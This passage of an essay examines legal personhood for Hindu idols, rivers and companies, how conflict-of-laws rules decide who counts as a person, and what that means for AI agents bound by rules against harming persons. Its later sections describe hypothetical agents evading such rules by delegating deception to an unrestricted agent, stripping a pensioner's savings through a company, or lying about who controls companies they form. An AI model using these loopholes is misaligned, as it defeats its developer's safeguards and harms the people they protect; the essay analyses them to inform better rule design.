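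Judges have usually identified the legal person in these cases with the donor's religious purpose, which the idol embodies, rather than with the god or the stone. In 1910 the Calcutta High Court upheld a gift for the worship of an image of the goddess Kali, although nobody had consecrated the image until four years after the donor's death. In another case, a river washed an idol away, and the men who held land in return for worshipping it refused to serve its replacement. The court held that the endowment had survived the loss of the original idol. Smashing an idol therefore destroys a sacred object but does not end the legal person.

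The leading case is the Privy Council's *Pramatha Nath Mullick v. Pradyumna Kumar Mullick And Anr* (1925). Mutty Lal Mullick, a rich man in Calcutta, consecrated an idol in his house before he died in 1846. His three grandsons later took turns looking after it for a year each. One of them moved the idol to his own house for his turns. In 1917 a brother objected, relying on a deed in which their father had dedicated a building to the idol and forbidden anyone to remove the idol from it without providing another building of at least equal value.

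In the Calcutta court, a lawyer conceded under questioning that on his argument the father could have thrown the family's idols into the river, because they were his property. The Privy Council rejected this view and held that an idol is a "juristic entity". The idol's manager has powers like those of someone running an infant's estate, but may not destroy, degrade or injure the idol. The deed gave the idol a building but did not dispose of the idol itself. Its location depended on "the will of the idol", expressed through its guardian, provided that the family could still worship it properly.

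In practice the idol's will was whatever the brother in charge wanted. The judges saw the danger in each brother arguing for himself with nobody representing the idol, so they sent the case back for the Calcutta court to appoint a disinterested person to represent the idol. They also wanted the women of the family to take part, because the women had a right to worship the idol but no say in managing it.

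A guardian's powers can matter a lot when the deity is rich. *Deities' Rights?* (Das Acevedo, 2023) describes the vaults of the Padmanabhaswamy temple in Kerala, where an official inventory in 2011 found gold chains eighteen feet long. Some people wanted to spend the treasure on hospitals and universities, while others said it belonged to the deity. In 2020 the Supreme Court of India upheld the former royal family's rights as guardians of the temple and its deity.

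### Ayodhya: the deity but not the land

The most important recent judgment on idols concerns a site in the city of Ayodhya that many Hindus believe is the birthplace of the god Ram. A mosque stood there from 1528 until a Hindu crowd demolished it in 1992. One of the lawsuits over the site named the deity Ram Lalla (Ram as a child) and the birthplace itself as claimants.

The lawyers for the birthplace argued that if the land was a legal person, nobody could own it, divide it or acquire it by long occupation. The lawyer for the Muslim side accepted that the deity was a legal person but objected that treating the land as one too would rule out any rival claim to it because of what one group of worshippers believed.

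In November 2019 the Supreme Court of India recognized the deity in the Ayodhya dispute as a legal person, but not the land. Prakash reports for the Tribune News Service that the court reasoned that recognizing the land would extinguish every competing claim to it "purely on the basis of the faith and belief of the devotees". The Hindu side still won, based on evidence about who had used the site. According to Rai (2019), in *The Ayodhya Dispute in India*, the court granted the deity the 2.77-acre site and ordered the government to set up a trust to hold it and to provide five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya for a mosque.

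The court's reasoning also applies to a rule against harm. If land were a person merely because someone revered it, anyone could make a neighbour's building work count as an assault by declaring the plot sacred.

### Sabarimala and the rights of a celibate god

An idol that can own land does not necessarily have the other rights of a human being. At the Sabarimala temple in Kerala, worshippers regard the deity Ayyappan as celibate, and the temple excluded women aged ten to fifty. In 2018 the Supreme Court of India struck down the ban by four votes to one.

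Das Acevedo describes the lawyer J. Sai Deepak's argument for keeping the Sabarimala temple's ban on women of menstruating age. Deepak argued that the temple was the home of its deity, Ayyappan, who could therefore decide whom to admit. He also argued that Ayyappan was a person under India's Constitution, with a right to follow his own religious duties and a right to privacy that covered his celibacy.

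Only Justice Chandrachud answered this argument in his opinion. He gave three reasons for rejecting it:

- A deity that is a person for some limited purposes does not thereby acquire constitutional rights.
- The right of religious denominations to manage their own affairs belongs to groups, so a single deity cannot claim it.
- Any right that Ayyappan did have to religious freedom would give way to the women's right not to be excluded.

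Das Acevedo thinks the court was right but should have given the argument more attention. She argues that Indian law treats a deity as able to receive things but unable to act, whereas constitutional rights belong to citizens who take part in governing themselves. A simpler reason for caution is that people always have to say what the deity wants. Some of Ayyappan's devotees said he wanted the ban, while the activist Trupti Desai, who is also devout, refused to believe that any god would want it.

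As the dispute continued in April 2026, the central government's lawyer asked a nine-judge bench to respect the attributes of deities and the sincere beliefs of worshippers, according to Verdictum (2026). *Sabarimala case* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that the judges finished hearing arguments in May and that one of them expected a verdict by December 18.

### Four rivers and lagoons

Lawmakers and courts have taken very different approaches to natural features, even when they use the same words.

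New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to settle a dispute with Māori tribes that went back to the nineteenth century. Two people speak for the river, one nominated by the tribes with interests in it and the other by the government. The river owns the parts of its bed that the state used to own, and the government paid NZ$30 million into a fund for its health. Under the Act, officials who make decisions affecting the river, such as whether to grant a water permit, must take account of its status and of four values, one of which is that the river is a single whole from the mountains to the sea. The Act does not list injuries to the river.

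The Act did not affect existing permits or private property, and it did not create ownership of the water. A hydroelectric scheme therefore still diverts water from the river's upper reaches under permits that run until 2039. The law has mostly changed how councils plan and whom they consult, and the river's representatives have rarely needed to go to court on its behalf.

In March 2017 the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand, where the Ganges rises, declared that the Ganges, the Yamuna and all their tributaries were legal persons. A citizen had complained about people encroaching on the banks. The court named senior officials as guardians but did not explain what would count as an injury to a river that millions of people bathe in, drink from and discharge waste into. It also had no authority over the other states the rivers flow through, or over Bangladesh.

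Das Acevedo calls the state a "decidedly reluctant" guardian. The state feared that flood victims could sue it for damage caused by the rivers, and it appealed. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling within four months, so the rivers' legal personality has had almost no effect.

**The Atrato River, Colombia.** Illegal gold miners had damaged the banks of the Atrato and poisoned it with mercury. In 2016 Colombia's Constitutional Court held that the river had rights to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration. The government and the riverside communities each provide guardians, and the communities chose fourteen people instead of a single representative. Pollution and illegal mining count as injuries to the river, and the court ordered the government to stop the mining and clean up the river within fixed periods.

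The guardians gained a recognized role in negotiations with ministries, but illegal dredges kept working the river and the mercury remained. Armed groups profit from the gold, and the area is unsafe for inspectors even with a court order. The court had also found violations of the residents' own rights to health, water and food. It could have ordered much the same clean-up on that basis, so it is hard to tell how much recognizing the river's rights added.

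**The Mar Menor, Spain.** Fertilizer from nearby farms feeds algae in this saltwater lagoon, and in 2019 and 2021 large numbers of its fish suffocated. Nearly 640,000 people signed a petition for a law making the lagoon and its drainage basin a legal person, and parliament passed the law in 2022. It gives them the right to exist, evolve naturally, and be protected and restored. Their guardians are representatives of the government and of local people, together with a scientific committee.

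Unlike New Zealand's law on the Whanganui River, Spain's law on the Mar Menor lagoon lets anyone sue in the lagoon's name. It also invalidates official decisions that violate the lagoon's rights. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in November 2024 after a challenge by the party Vox. But the government did not complete the rules for the guardians until 2025, and nitrates already in the groundwater will keep reaching the lagoon regardless of how courts rule.

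These four cases are too few and too different to show whether legal personality makes water cleaner. They suggest that a guardian needs money, a clear legal power and some independence from the authorities who permit the damage. The Whanganui's guardians have the best combination of these, but New Zealand is also a rich country and no armed groups operate along the river.

### Newer persons, and laws against them

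The practice is still spreading. In 2024 a Peruvian court recognized rights of the Marañón River, which oil spills had polluted, after a group of Indigenous Kukama women sued. In January 2025 New Zealand's parliament made the mountain Taranaki and the peaks around it a legal person, with four guardians from the local tribes and four appointed by the government. In November 2025 the Colorado River Indian Tribes, whose reservation is in Arizona and California, recognized the Colorado River as a person under tribal law.

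Several American states have moved in the opposite direction. In February 2019 voters in Toledo, Ohio, gave Lake Erie a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". A farm sued the next day, and a federal judge later struck the measure down as too vague, because he thought nobody could tell how much fertilizer would infringe the lake's right to flourish. By then Ohio had passed a law to keep ecosystems from suing.

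In 2020 Florida barred its local governments from granting rights to nature. Voters in Orange County approved rights for their waterways that November by about nine to one, but a court dismissed a suit brought in the name of two lakes, two streams and a marsh because the state law overrode the county's. Idaho passed its own ban in 2022. Utah's 2024 law, among the broadest, bars any government body in the state from granting or recognizing legal personhood for bodies of water, land, plants, animals, the weather, objects in space and AI, among other things.

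Supporters of these bans worry that anyone could claim to speak for a lake and sue any farmer. The Toledo judge's ruling shows the worry is reasonable when a measure does not define injury. But even under a ban on legal personality, a factory that poisons a stream in Utah still breaks environmental statutes, and the government or an affected resident can still sue. The ban only stops the stream from suing in its own right, which is the gap that concerned Stone.

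### A dam for a town

Suppose a water company asks an AI agent to plan a dam on a small river that is a legal person. The agent must not harm any person. In a normal summer the river carries 1 cubic metre of water a second. The dam would supply a town of 100,000 people with 150 litres each a day, or about 0.17 cubic metres a second. That would leave 0.83 in the river, more than the 0.6 that the fish need.

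If any loss of water harms the river, the agent must refuse, and every well in the valley is harmful too. That would be like counting every lost customer as a harm to the bakery, so a baseline is needed here as well. The flow the fish need is a better baseline than the flow the river would have if nobody lived there. In a drought that cut the flow to 0.7 cubic metres a second, the agent could take only 0.1, or 86 litres a day for each resident. That is enough for basic needs, but it means strict rationing unless the reservoir has water to spare.

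The river's guardians might set a different limit or refuse the dam. "Harm" could therefore mean physical damage, a breach of the guardians' decision, or injury to the people who depend on the river. The same choice between meanings arises when a temple needs to repair a cracked idol.

| What happens | Damage to the thing | Breach of the guardians' decision | Injury to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guardians approve the dam, and fish die in a drought | Yes | No | Yes, if people live by fishing |
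| The guardians refuse, but the company builds the dam and leaves enough water | No | Yes | Yes, if the river is sacred to residents |
| A temple's manager sends a cracked idol away for a month's repair | No | No | Only if worship suffers |
| A stranger secretly takes the idol, repairs it perfectly and returns it | No | Yes | Yes |

If "person" keeps its legal meaning in a rule against harming persons, whether the rule protects a river depends on where the river is. In New Zealand, an agent following the rule would have to treat the Whanganui River as a person. But the Act that made the river a legal person also lets the old hydroelectric scheme continue, so not every diversion of its water is a wrong. The rule would not protect a river in Utah as a person, because rivers are not legal persons there.

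People who think only human beings matter in their own right would consider the people in the town and the valley. The town's need for water is a strong reason to build, but under a side constraint it does not offset a serious injury to a fishing village. People who think all sentient animals matter in their own right would also count the fish, which may have a better claim to protection than the river does.

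The view that organizations can be wronged does not extend to rivers, because a river has no procedures for forming beliefs or aims. A tribe or a board of guardians may have such procedures, and a company that builds despite that group's refusal wrongs the group.

The list of protected interests forbids damaging or taking someone else's property, but the Whanganui River owns only part of its bed and not its water, so an agent could drain a river like it without breaking the rule. The list needs a separate item on diverting or polluting protected waters.

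### Moving a goddess

The Alaknanda hydroelectric project in Uttarakhand raised both problems. Its dam would have flooded the temple of the goddess Dhari Devi, so the company planned to move her to a platform about 21 metres higher. Engineers considered leaving the sacred rock in place inside a dry well, but worshippers did not want the goddess hidden from the village she faced. The temple's committee supported the platform.

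Others disagreed. Down To Earth's *SC rejects plea against relocating Dhari Devi* reports that one petitioner wanted the deity kept at her original spot, arguing that any disturbance would violate people's right to worship. The environment ministry took a similar position in May 2013, according to Down To Earth's *Gods must be dazed*. The Supreme Court of India allowed the project that August, finding that raising the temple had not affected the devotees' rights because the temple remained attached to the sacred rock.

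By then the goddess had moved, and floods had devastated the region soon afterwards. Das Acevedo writes that many residents blamed the goddess's anger, while the company called the disaster an act of god. A tribunal rejected both explanations and held the company liable for neglecting safety precautions.

In the Dhari Devi case, the court asked whether the worshippers had suffered, an approach that someone who thinks only human beings matter could accept. It also fits a 1956 Indian ruling that the true beneficiaries of a religious endowment are the worshippers. On the legal view, the deity also counts as a person in India, where the Supreme Court has held that an idol is an "individual" for income tax, although American judges normally reserve that word for human beings. On either view, the temple's manager may send a cracked idol for repair if worship can continue. Many Hindu temples already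 allow worship to continue during building work by moving the deity's presence into a temporary image.

If organizations can be wronged, the stranger who secretly borrows the idol wrongs the temple's committee. If a single hereditary manager makes all the temple's decisions, there may be no separate organization to wrong. The list of interests forbids the theft but doesn't include access to worship, so an agent could lawfully buy the land around a temple and close the path to it. A developer who wants to protect access to worship has to add it to the list.

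For an AI agent, the guardians' decision is the most practical test of harm, because the agent can usually find out what they decided but cannot judge what a goddess or a river wants. But as in *Mullick*, a guardian's consent should not allow anyone to destroy what he guards, and the agent should look for an independent opinion when the guardian stands to gain. For example, the officials whom the Uttarakhand court chose as guardians of the Ganges served governments that also approve dams.

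This test does not protect most rivers, because they have no guardians. A developer who wants to protect them can forbid serious environmental damage directly, without calling any river a person.

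## Which country's law decides who is a person

The same kind of firm can be a legal person in one country but not in another. If two sisters run a bakery as partners, their firm is a legal person in Edinburgh under the *Partnership Act 1890*, but not in Newcastle. According to the British tax authority's guidance *Scottish partnerships*, this makes very little difference to tax, because Parliament has legislated to treat the two countries alike. It matters more for debts. Another page of guidance, *Entity to be registered*, explains that a Scottish firm owes its own debts and that the partners have to pay only if the firm's assets run out.

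If an agent steals £5,000 from the sisters' business, the legal victim is the firm if the business is in Edinburgh, but the sisters themselves if it is in Newcastle. It is theft in both cases, and the sisters are left equally worse off.

The border matters more for a river, because it may have no human owner for the law to protect instead. In 2019 Bangladesh's High Court declared all the country's rivers legal persons. India's Supreme Court had already suspended the ruling that made the Ganges one. The Ganges is therefore a legal person in Bangladesh, where it is called the Padma, but not in India.

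Courts deal with such differences through private international law, also called the conflict of laws. Each country has its own version. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes the question of which country's courts may hear a dispute from the question of which country's law governs it. For example, a judge in London may have to decide a case under Indian law.

### Incorporation and the real seat

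English and American courts use the incorporation rule, under which the law of the place where a company is registered determines whether it is a person. German courts traditionally used the real-seat rule, which instead applies the law of the place from which the company is actually run.

The two rules conflicted in *Überseering BV v Nordic Construction Company Baumanagement GmbH* (2002), a European Court of Justice case. Überseering was a Dutch company that owned a garage and a motel in Düsseldorf. It hired a German firm to refurbish them, complained that the paintwork was defective, and sued for about 1.16 million marks. By then two Germans living in Düsseldorf had bought all its shares. The German courts concluded that the company had moved its real seat to Düsseldorf, so German law decided whether it was a person. Because it had never incorporated in Germany, they held, it could not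 sue. A different German court, however, had ordered the same company to pay architects' fees.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice preferred the real-seat rule because founders who can choose where to incorporate will pick the law that suits them best, even though the company's conduct also affects people where it does business. German law required limited companies to have a minimum amount of capital, to protect creditors, and gave some employees a say in management. Owners could avoid both by registering abroad.

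The European Court of Justice held that Germany had to recognize the legal capacity that Überseering had under Dutch law. A company exists only through the national law that created it, so requiring Überseering to reincorporate in Germany was an "outright negation" of its freedom to do business across the EU. The court accepted that protecting creditors or employees might justify some restrictions on foreign companies, but not a refusal to recognize that they exist.

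The ruling does not help companies from most countries outside the EU. In 2021 a Munich appeal court held that, after Brexit, an English limited company run from Germany no longer counted as a limited company under German law. If the bakery's owner moved to Munich and managed her English company from her flat, a German court might recognise only her as a person, while an English court would still recognise both her and the company.

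The real-seat rule also works badly for companies run by AI agents. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces European market rules in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, argued in *Überseering* that computers were already making it hard to locate a company's centre, because its decision-makers no longer had to be there. Locating the centre would be even harder if an AI agent made the company's decisions.

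### A ruined temple and an Arab bank

Companies exist in almost every country, so a court asked to recognize a foreign company knows what kind of thing it is. In 1991 English courts decided two cases about foreign legal persons of a kind that did not exist in English law.

In 1976 a labourer digging near a ruined twelfth-century temple in Pathur, in southern India, found a bronze of the god Śiva dancing, which he sold. Smugglers took it to London, where a Canadian company, Bumper Development, bought it and the police later seized it. Richard Davis, a historian of religion, explains that it was unclear whether the Indian government had any legal claim to the bronze. The Indian website Brhat, summarizing a book by Davis, lists the other claimants on the Indian side: the state of Tamil Nadu, the temple's executive officer, the temple and eventually Śiva himself. The trial judge found that Śiva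 was among those with a good claim to the bronze and ordered Bumper to give it back.

In *Bumper Development Corporation Ltd v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, the Court of Appeal agreed that the temple could sue. Lord Justice Purchas found it conceptually difficult to accept a claimant that was, on one view, "little more than a pile of stones". A temple in England could not have sued in its own name. But the Pathur temple was a legal person in India, and the court recognized it out of comity, the respect that courts show for other countries' laws. English judges treat foreign law as a fact that expert witnesses prove, and they may not reject uncontradicted expert evidence unless it is patently absurd.

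The bronze went back to India, where officials put it in a guarded concrete vault, away from worshippers. Recognizing the temple as a legal person protected its property but did not revive the worship for which the bronze was meant.

In *Arab Monetary Fund v. Hashim and Others* (1991), a House of Lords case, the claimant was an international bank that twenty Arab states and Palestine had set up by treaty. It alleged that its former director-general, Jawad Hashim, had stolen about $50 million and that several banks had helped him launder it. The banks replied that the Fund did not exist in English law, since a treaty has no effect there until Parliament acts. The Court of Appeal reluctantly agreed. Lord Donaldson thought that unless Parliament acted, an international organization was "as much a fact as a tree, a road or a hill", but not a person.

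The House of Lords reversed this by four votes to one. The Fund had its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, and the United Arab Emirates had made it a legal person by decree. Lord Templeman saw no difference between the decree and registering a company, and English courts had recognized foreign corporations since at least 1728. The banks also argued that if the decree had created a person, the 21 members must have created 21 funds, and nobody could tell which one Hashim had stolen from. Templeman replied that there was only one Fund, because there was one head office, one board of governors and one director-general.

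Lord Lowry dissented because he thought the decree had only recognized a body the treaty had already created. A state that creates a corporation can normally dissolve it, and the Emirates could not dissolve the Fund. This is a good argument about what the decree did, but accepting it would have let the defendants escape because their alleged victim did not exist. Hoffmann, the trial judge, gave the best reason for recognizing foreign persons, which is that it is inconvenient for an entity to exist in one country but not in another.

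The English courts could not have recognized the Fund if no state had given it personality in its own law. Courts also refuse to apply foreign laws that offend their basic principles. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq issued a decree dissolving Kuwait Airways and giving its aircraft to Iraqi Airways. In 2002 the House of Lords refused to recognize the decree.

A court that recognizes a foreign legal person accepts only that the claimant exists. To decide whether anyone has wronged it, the court applies the law that governs the wrong, which in the EU is usually the law of the country where the damage occurs. On this reasoning, an English court would probably let the guardians of New Zealand's Whanganui River sue in the river's name, but would apply New Zealand law to decide whether someone had injured it there.

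### Whose law an AI agent should follow

An AI agent can act in several countries at once, and its developer has to tell it which law to use. Kolt and colleagues list the main options: the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is, or where the people it affects are. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. An agent might rely on location data, what it knows about the user, or a contract that names a governing law.

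Contracts will not help much in settling which country's law applies. *Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations* (2026) notes that an EU regulation, Rome II, lets businesses agree in advance which law will govern wrongs between them. But such an agreement cannot take away the rights of outsiders, and the people an agent harms are often outsiders.

If several laws are relevant, the developer also has to choose whether the agent protects everything that at least one of them protects or only what all of them protect. If adding another country's law changes the protected class, it enlarges the class under the first option and shrinks it under the second.

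### Four countries and one river

Suppose an American company develops an agent and runs it on servers in Ireland. An engineer in Mumbai uses it to manage the waste tanks of a dairy factory beside the Whanganui River. The tanks are almost full. The agent can send for tankers, which would cost NZ$20,000, or empty the waste into the river, which would kill the fish along a two-kilometre stretch but hurt no human being. New Zealand's pollution laws would forbid dumping the waste. The question here is whether the agent's own rule against harming any "person", in the legal sense, also forbids it.

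| Rule | Law that applies | Is the river a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent operates | Ireland, India or New Zealand, depending on what "operates" means | Unclear |
| Where its servers are | Ireland | No |
| Where its developer or deployer is | The United States, or India if the engineer's firm is the deployer | No |
| Where those affected are | New Zealand | Yes |
| Protect what any of these laws protects | All four | Yes |
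| Protect only what all of them protect | All four | No |

(The fourth rule has to count the river itself, or the people who live beside it, as affected.)

The table considers only the persons that each country's own law creates. If "Irish law" also includes Ireland's rules for recognizing foreign persons, an Irish court might well follow *Bumper* and accept the river. Indian courts, which are used to claims by idols, might do the same. Most of the disagreement would then disappear, though perhaps not in Utah, which bans recognizing rivers as persons. A rule against harming persons could therefore protect the river from an agent made in California but not from one made in Utah.

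### Stability, forum shopping and legislatures abroad

Forum shopping usually means suing in whichever country's courts are most favourable. A developer or user could do something similar by arranging for a convenient law to govern the agent.

The applicable law is easiest to change under the server rule, which uses the law of the place where the server is located. A cloud company can move a job from Dublin to Ohio in the middle of a task, which could change who counts as a person. A developer could also rent servers wherever the law recognizes the fewest persons.

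Using the law of the developer's country is more stable, and the developer can test the agent against that law before release. But a few companies in a few countries make most of the leading agents, so those countries' legislatures would decide who is a person for everyone else. If New Zealand's Parliament made a river a person, American-made agents operating in New Zealand could ignore the river's legal status. Using the law of the deployer's or user's country would spread this power more widely, but users can lie about where they are.

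A rule that applies the law of the place affected is harder to manipulate, because nobody can move a place such as a river. The rule is weaker when harm has no clear location. *Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations* argues that the place of the harmful event is a poor test for cross-border data transfers. If an agent leaks a database of customers in sixty countries, this rule may point to sixty laws.

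Nobody can escape the "any" rule by adding a country, but the rule lets every relevant legislature bind the agent. For example, a parliament could declare a statue of the ruling party's founder to be a legal person and treat mockery of the founder as an injury to it. If a law is relevant wherever someone can read the agent's output, an agent in Ireland could then no longer help anyone write a joke about the founder.

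Under the "all" rule, an entity counts as a person only if every country involved recognizes it as one, so any single legislature can deny it protection. Someone who wants to pollute the Whanganui River only has to involve one country that does not recognize it. A government that stripped a minority of legal personality could also end the protection those people have from harm by any agent with some connection to the country. No developer should accept that, so any version of the rule must protect human beings regardless of their legal status.

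A better approach is to copy the courts and let the law that created an entity decide whether it is a person, and the law of the place affected decide what counts as harming it. Every agent, wherever its servers were, would then treat the Whanganui, the Pathur temple and the bakery company as persons. This still would not deal with the statue if people read the joke in the statue's own country. The agent would need an exception like the one that let the House of Lords ignore Iraq's decree, and the developer would have to decide when the exception applies.

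A developer who protects only human beings avoids most of this problem, because the rule defines who counts. A developer who uses the list of protected interests avoids less of it, because some law still has to determine who can own property, as Indian law did for the temple in *Bumper*.

### How well models identify the right law

An agent can apply these rules only if it notices that the country matters. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts that named no country, on subjects such as unemployment insurance. They tested each prompt in English and Chinese under three sets of instructions and classified all 2,520 responses by hand. When the instructions required a single answer, 74.5 percent of responses to English prompts assumed American rules, and 53.3 percent of responses to Chinese prompts assumed China's. All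 seven models showed this pattern. Without that requirement, responses to the English prompts were often general or compared several countries.

So if the engineer in Mumbai writes in English, the agent may apply American law to a New Zealand river even though no one chose that law. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location or state which country its answer covers. But their prompts were bare noun phrases, and an agent running a dairy would have many more clues about its location.

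Models answer legal questions much more accurately when told which country's law applies. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 6,149 questions about how the law in China, California and Germany treats the same facts. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's later approval, while in California the teenager may be able to cancel it. Given one legal system at a time, the four leading closed models were right at least 97.8 percent of the time. When they had to match conclusions from a pool to all three legal systems, Claude Opus 4.8 got every match right in 86.9 percent of cases, Qwen3.7-Max in 71.8 percent, GPT-5.6 in 43.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.5 percent.

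Newer models have since surpassed these. The test also supplied the countries, so it did not measure whether a model can work out which law applies. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 60 cases in private international law and found that they did better when software enforced the legal rules during and after generation. Kolt and colleagues call for evaluations of whether systems can identify the applicable jurisdiction in practice, but no evaluation seems to have tested this for the question of who is a person.

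Researchers could test this by writing cases like the dairy's, changing one location at a time, and comparing the agent's answers under each rule with those of lawyers from the countries involved. They could also have users lie about where they are. If agents can usually find out where an action will have effects, that would favour the law of the place affected. If they often get this wrong, or if most actions affect dozens of countries, the developer's law would be a more predictable default. The case for the "any" rule depends on how many ordinary tasks agents would refuse under it, compared with how many victims the other rules would leave unprotected.

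## Creating or using legal entities to change who is protected

People can create or dissolve a legal person without crossing a border. In England, registering a company online costs about £100 and usually takes a day or so, and having it struck off the register costs less. If an AI agent's rule protects legal persons, anyone who can file the forms, possibly including the agent itself, can change whom the rule protects.

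Someone can add to the persons a rule protects, or remove one of them, by filing forms. They can also put a company between a harmful act and its victim, so that the rule no longer seems to apply.

### A thousand new companies

Suppose a river is about to burst its banks, and a city's AI agent can open a gate that floods either a row of warehouses or a street of houses. The agent's rule is to harm as few persons as possible. Flooding the warehouses would harm 30 traders and 10 companies, while flooding the houses would harm 300 residents. Now suppose that, a week earlier, one of the traders had registered 1,000 companies and sold each of them a pallet of his stock.

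| What the agent counts | Harmed if it floods the warehouses | Harmed if it floods the houses | What it floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal persons, before the filings | 40 | 300 | Warehouses |
| Legal persons, after the filings | 1,040 | 300 | Houses |
| Human beings, before or after | 30 | 300 | Warehouses |
| Money lost, before or after | £2 million | £9 million | Warehouses |

The filings cost about £100,000, which is worthwhile for the trader if the stock was worth more than that. The warehouses contain the same goods as before, but the agent now floods the houses, and 300 people lose their homes.

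Splitting a business does not affect a rule that adds up financial losses, although such a rule favours the rich. Splitting matters less under a side constraint, which already forbids harming even one protected person. But it can remove protection under a rule that ignores trivial losses. If the bakery had divided its £20,000 equally among 1,000 companies, a thief could take all of it and the rule would ignore the theft, because each company would lose only £20.

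### Mergers, dissolutions and go-betweens

Suppose the chain's agent steals the £20,000 from the bakery company, and the chain then buys the company cheaply because it is short of cash. In an American merger, the surviving company normally inherits the other's legal claims, so the chain would hold a worthless claim against itself. If an English chain instead dissolved the bakery company, the claim would pass to the Crown, which has little reason to pursue it. Either way, the bakery company would no longer exist, so an agent that later checks whom it has harmed would not count it.

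A go-between can also act for the wrongdoer. An agent that must not deceive anyone could register a company, put a second AI agent with no such rule in charge of it, and let that agent pose as the hotel. OpenAI's latest Model Spec tells models not to get around restrictions by delegating, but the bread chain's one-sentence rule does not mention delegation.

An agent can also use a legal entity to put a victim's property outside a rule's protection. If the rule protects only human beings, the agent could persuade a retired baker to put her savings into a company, supposedly to save tax, and then empty the company's account. The agent might argue that it took nothing from her because the money belonged to the company.

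Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a cheaper fare after his flight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) regards the decision as a direct refusal to separate an AI system from the company using it. The question would have been harder if Air Canada had put the chatbot in a subsidiary, but the airline would probably still have been liable if the subsidiary was speaking on its behalf.

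### What AI agents can do today

An AI agent with a web browser and a payment card can already do most of the work of forming a company, which is mostly filling out forms and paying a fee. Agents can also run a business. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, where an agent called Luna decides what to stock, sets prices and hires the employees.

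An English company must still have at least one human director, and since November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identity. Delaware corporations must also have human directors. But one person can be a director of 1,000 companies.

*AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, by da Costa, reports a claim by Justice Conder of the ClawBank project that his agent, Manfred, began and completed the process of legally forming its own corporation by itself. A social-media account in Manfred's name posted that it had a federal tax number and an insured bank account, and did not "need permission to exist".

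The claim is doubtful. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) points out that the application for the tax number must name a human who ultimately controls the company. Either the form was inaccurate, or Conder or someone else filled that role and Manfred does not officially control its company. Manfred may well have done the paperwork, as an assistant might for an employer.

An agent could probably register 1,000 companies now if a human cooperated. Otherwise, it would have to lie about who was in charge.

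### Bayern's company without members

The American law professor Shawn Bayern argues that software can control a company with no human owner at all. His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a common American business form. An LLC's owners are its "members", and a contract called the operating agreement sets its internal rules. As Bayern, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, explains it, the argument has four steps:

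1. Someone forms an LLC with herself as its only member.
2. The operating agreement gives legal effect to a program's output. If the program decides to buy a van, the LLC has decided to buy it.
3. The agreement provides that the LLC will continue even if it has no members.
4. She withdraws, which leaves nobody with the power to change the agreement.

The third step is the most contentious. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this rule as a default that the operating agreement can change. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

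Lawyers often reply that a court would find this result absurd, or would hold that no legislature meant to give software such power. Bayern answers that legislatures are moving toward giving software this power. Vermont, for example, lets blockchain software govern an LLC "in whole or in part". He also doubts that anyone would be in a position to object. A homeowner who sells her house to a software-controlled LLC at a fair price, for instance, has no good reason to demand it back. He thinks courts could not sensibly distinguish such an LLC from one whose single human member never intervenes.

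Bayern's last reply is the strongest, because it applies even if the courts reject memberless companies. He is less convincing about who could object, since a state attorney general, a tax authority or an unpaid creditor might have good reason to. A bank can also refuse to open an account. He has shown that the statutes leave room for such a company, but not that a court would uphold it against a serious challenge.

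*Human Indignity* (2018) describes how Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, built on this work. In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), LoPucki warned that companies with no human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to imprison helps most. He thought governments would struggle to stop them. American states often do not know who controls the companies they charter, and a company can move to a more permissive state or country. States also compete for incorporation fees, which gives each a reason to be lenient.

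### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware. In July 2026 its secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, the head of the company Norm Ai, announced a plan to test companies managed by AI agents. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) explain in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, could own property, take on debts and sue in its own name. Its single member, either a human being or another entity, would have to keep it adequately funded.

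The member would not be liable for the AIC's debts unless it underfunded the company or used it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) mentions another exception, for activities outside the company's stated purpose that the member knew or should have known about.

AICs could operate only in a 30-month trial, and none could be a bank. A committee that includes Delaware's attorney general and chief justice would decide which ones to admit. Each AIC would have to keep a log of its activities and tell anyone it deals with that it is part of a test. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business anyway, and that if the law doesn't provide for them, the business will move offshore, where no court can reach it.

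Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the liability shield seemed excessive and that its supporters had not adequately justified it. Quinn reports that many records companies give regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law under the draft, which would make it hard for outsiders to judge the trial. Delaware also has a financial interest, since corporate taxes and fees provide about a third of its revenue.

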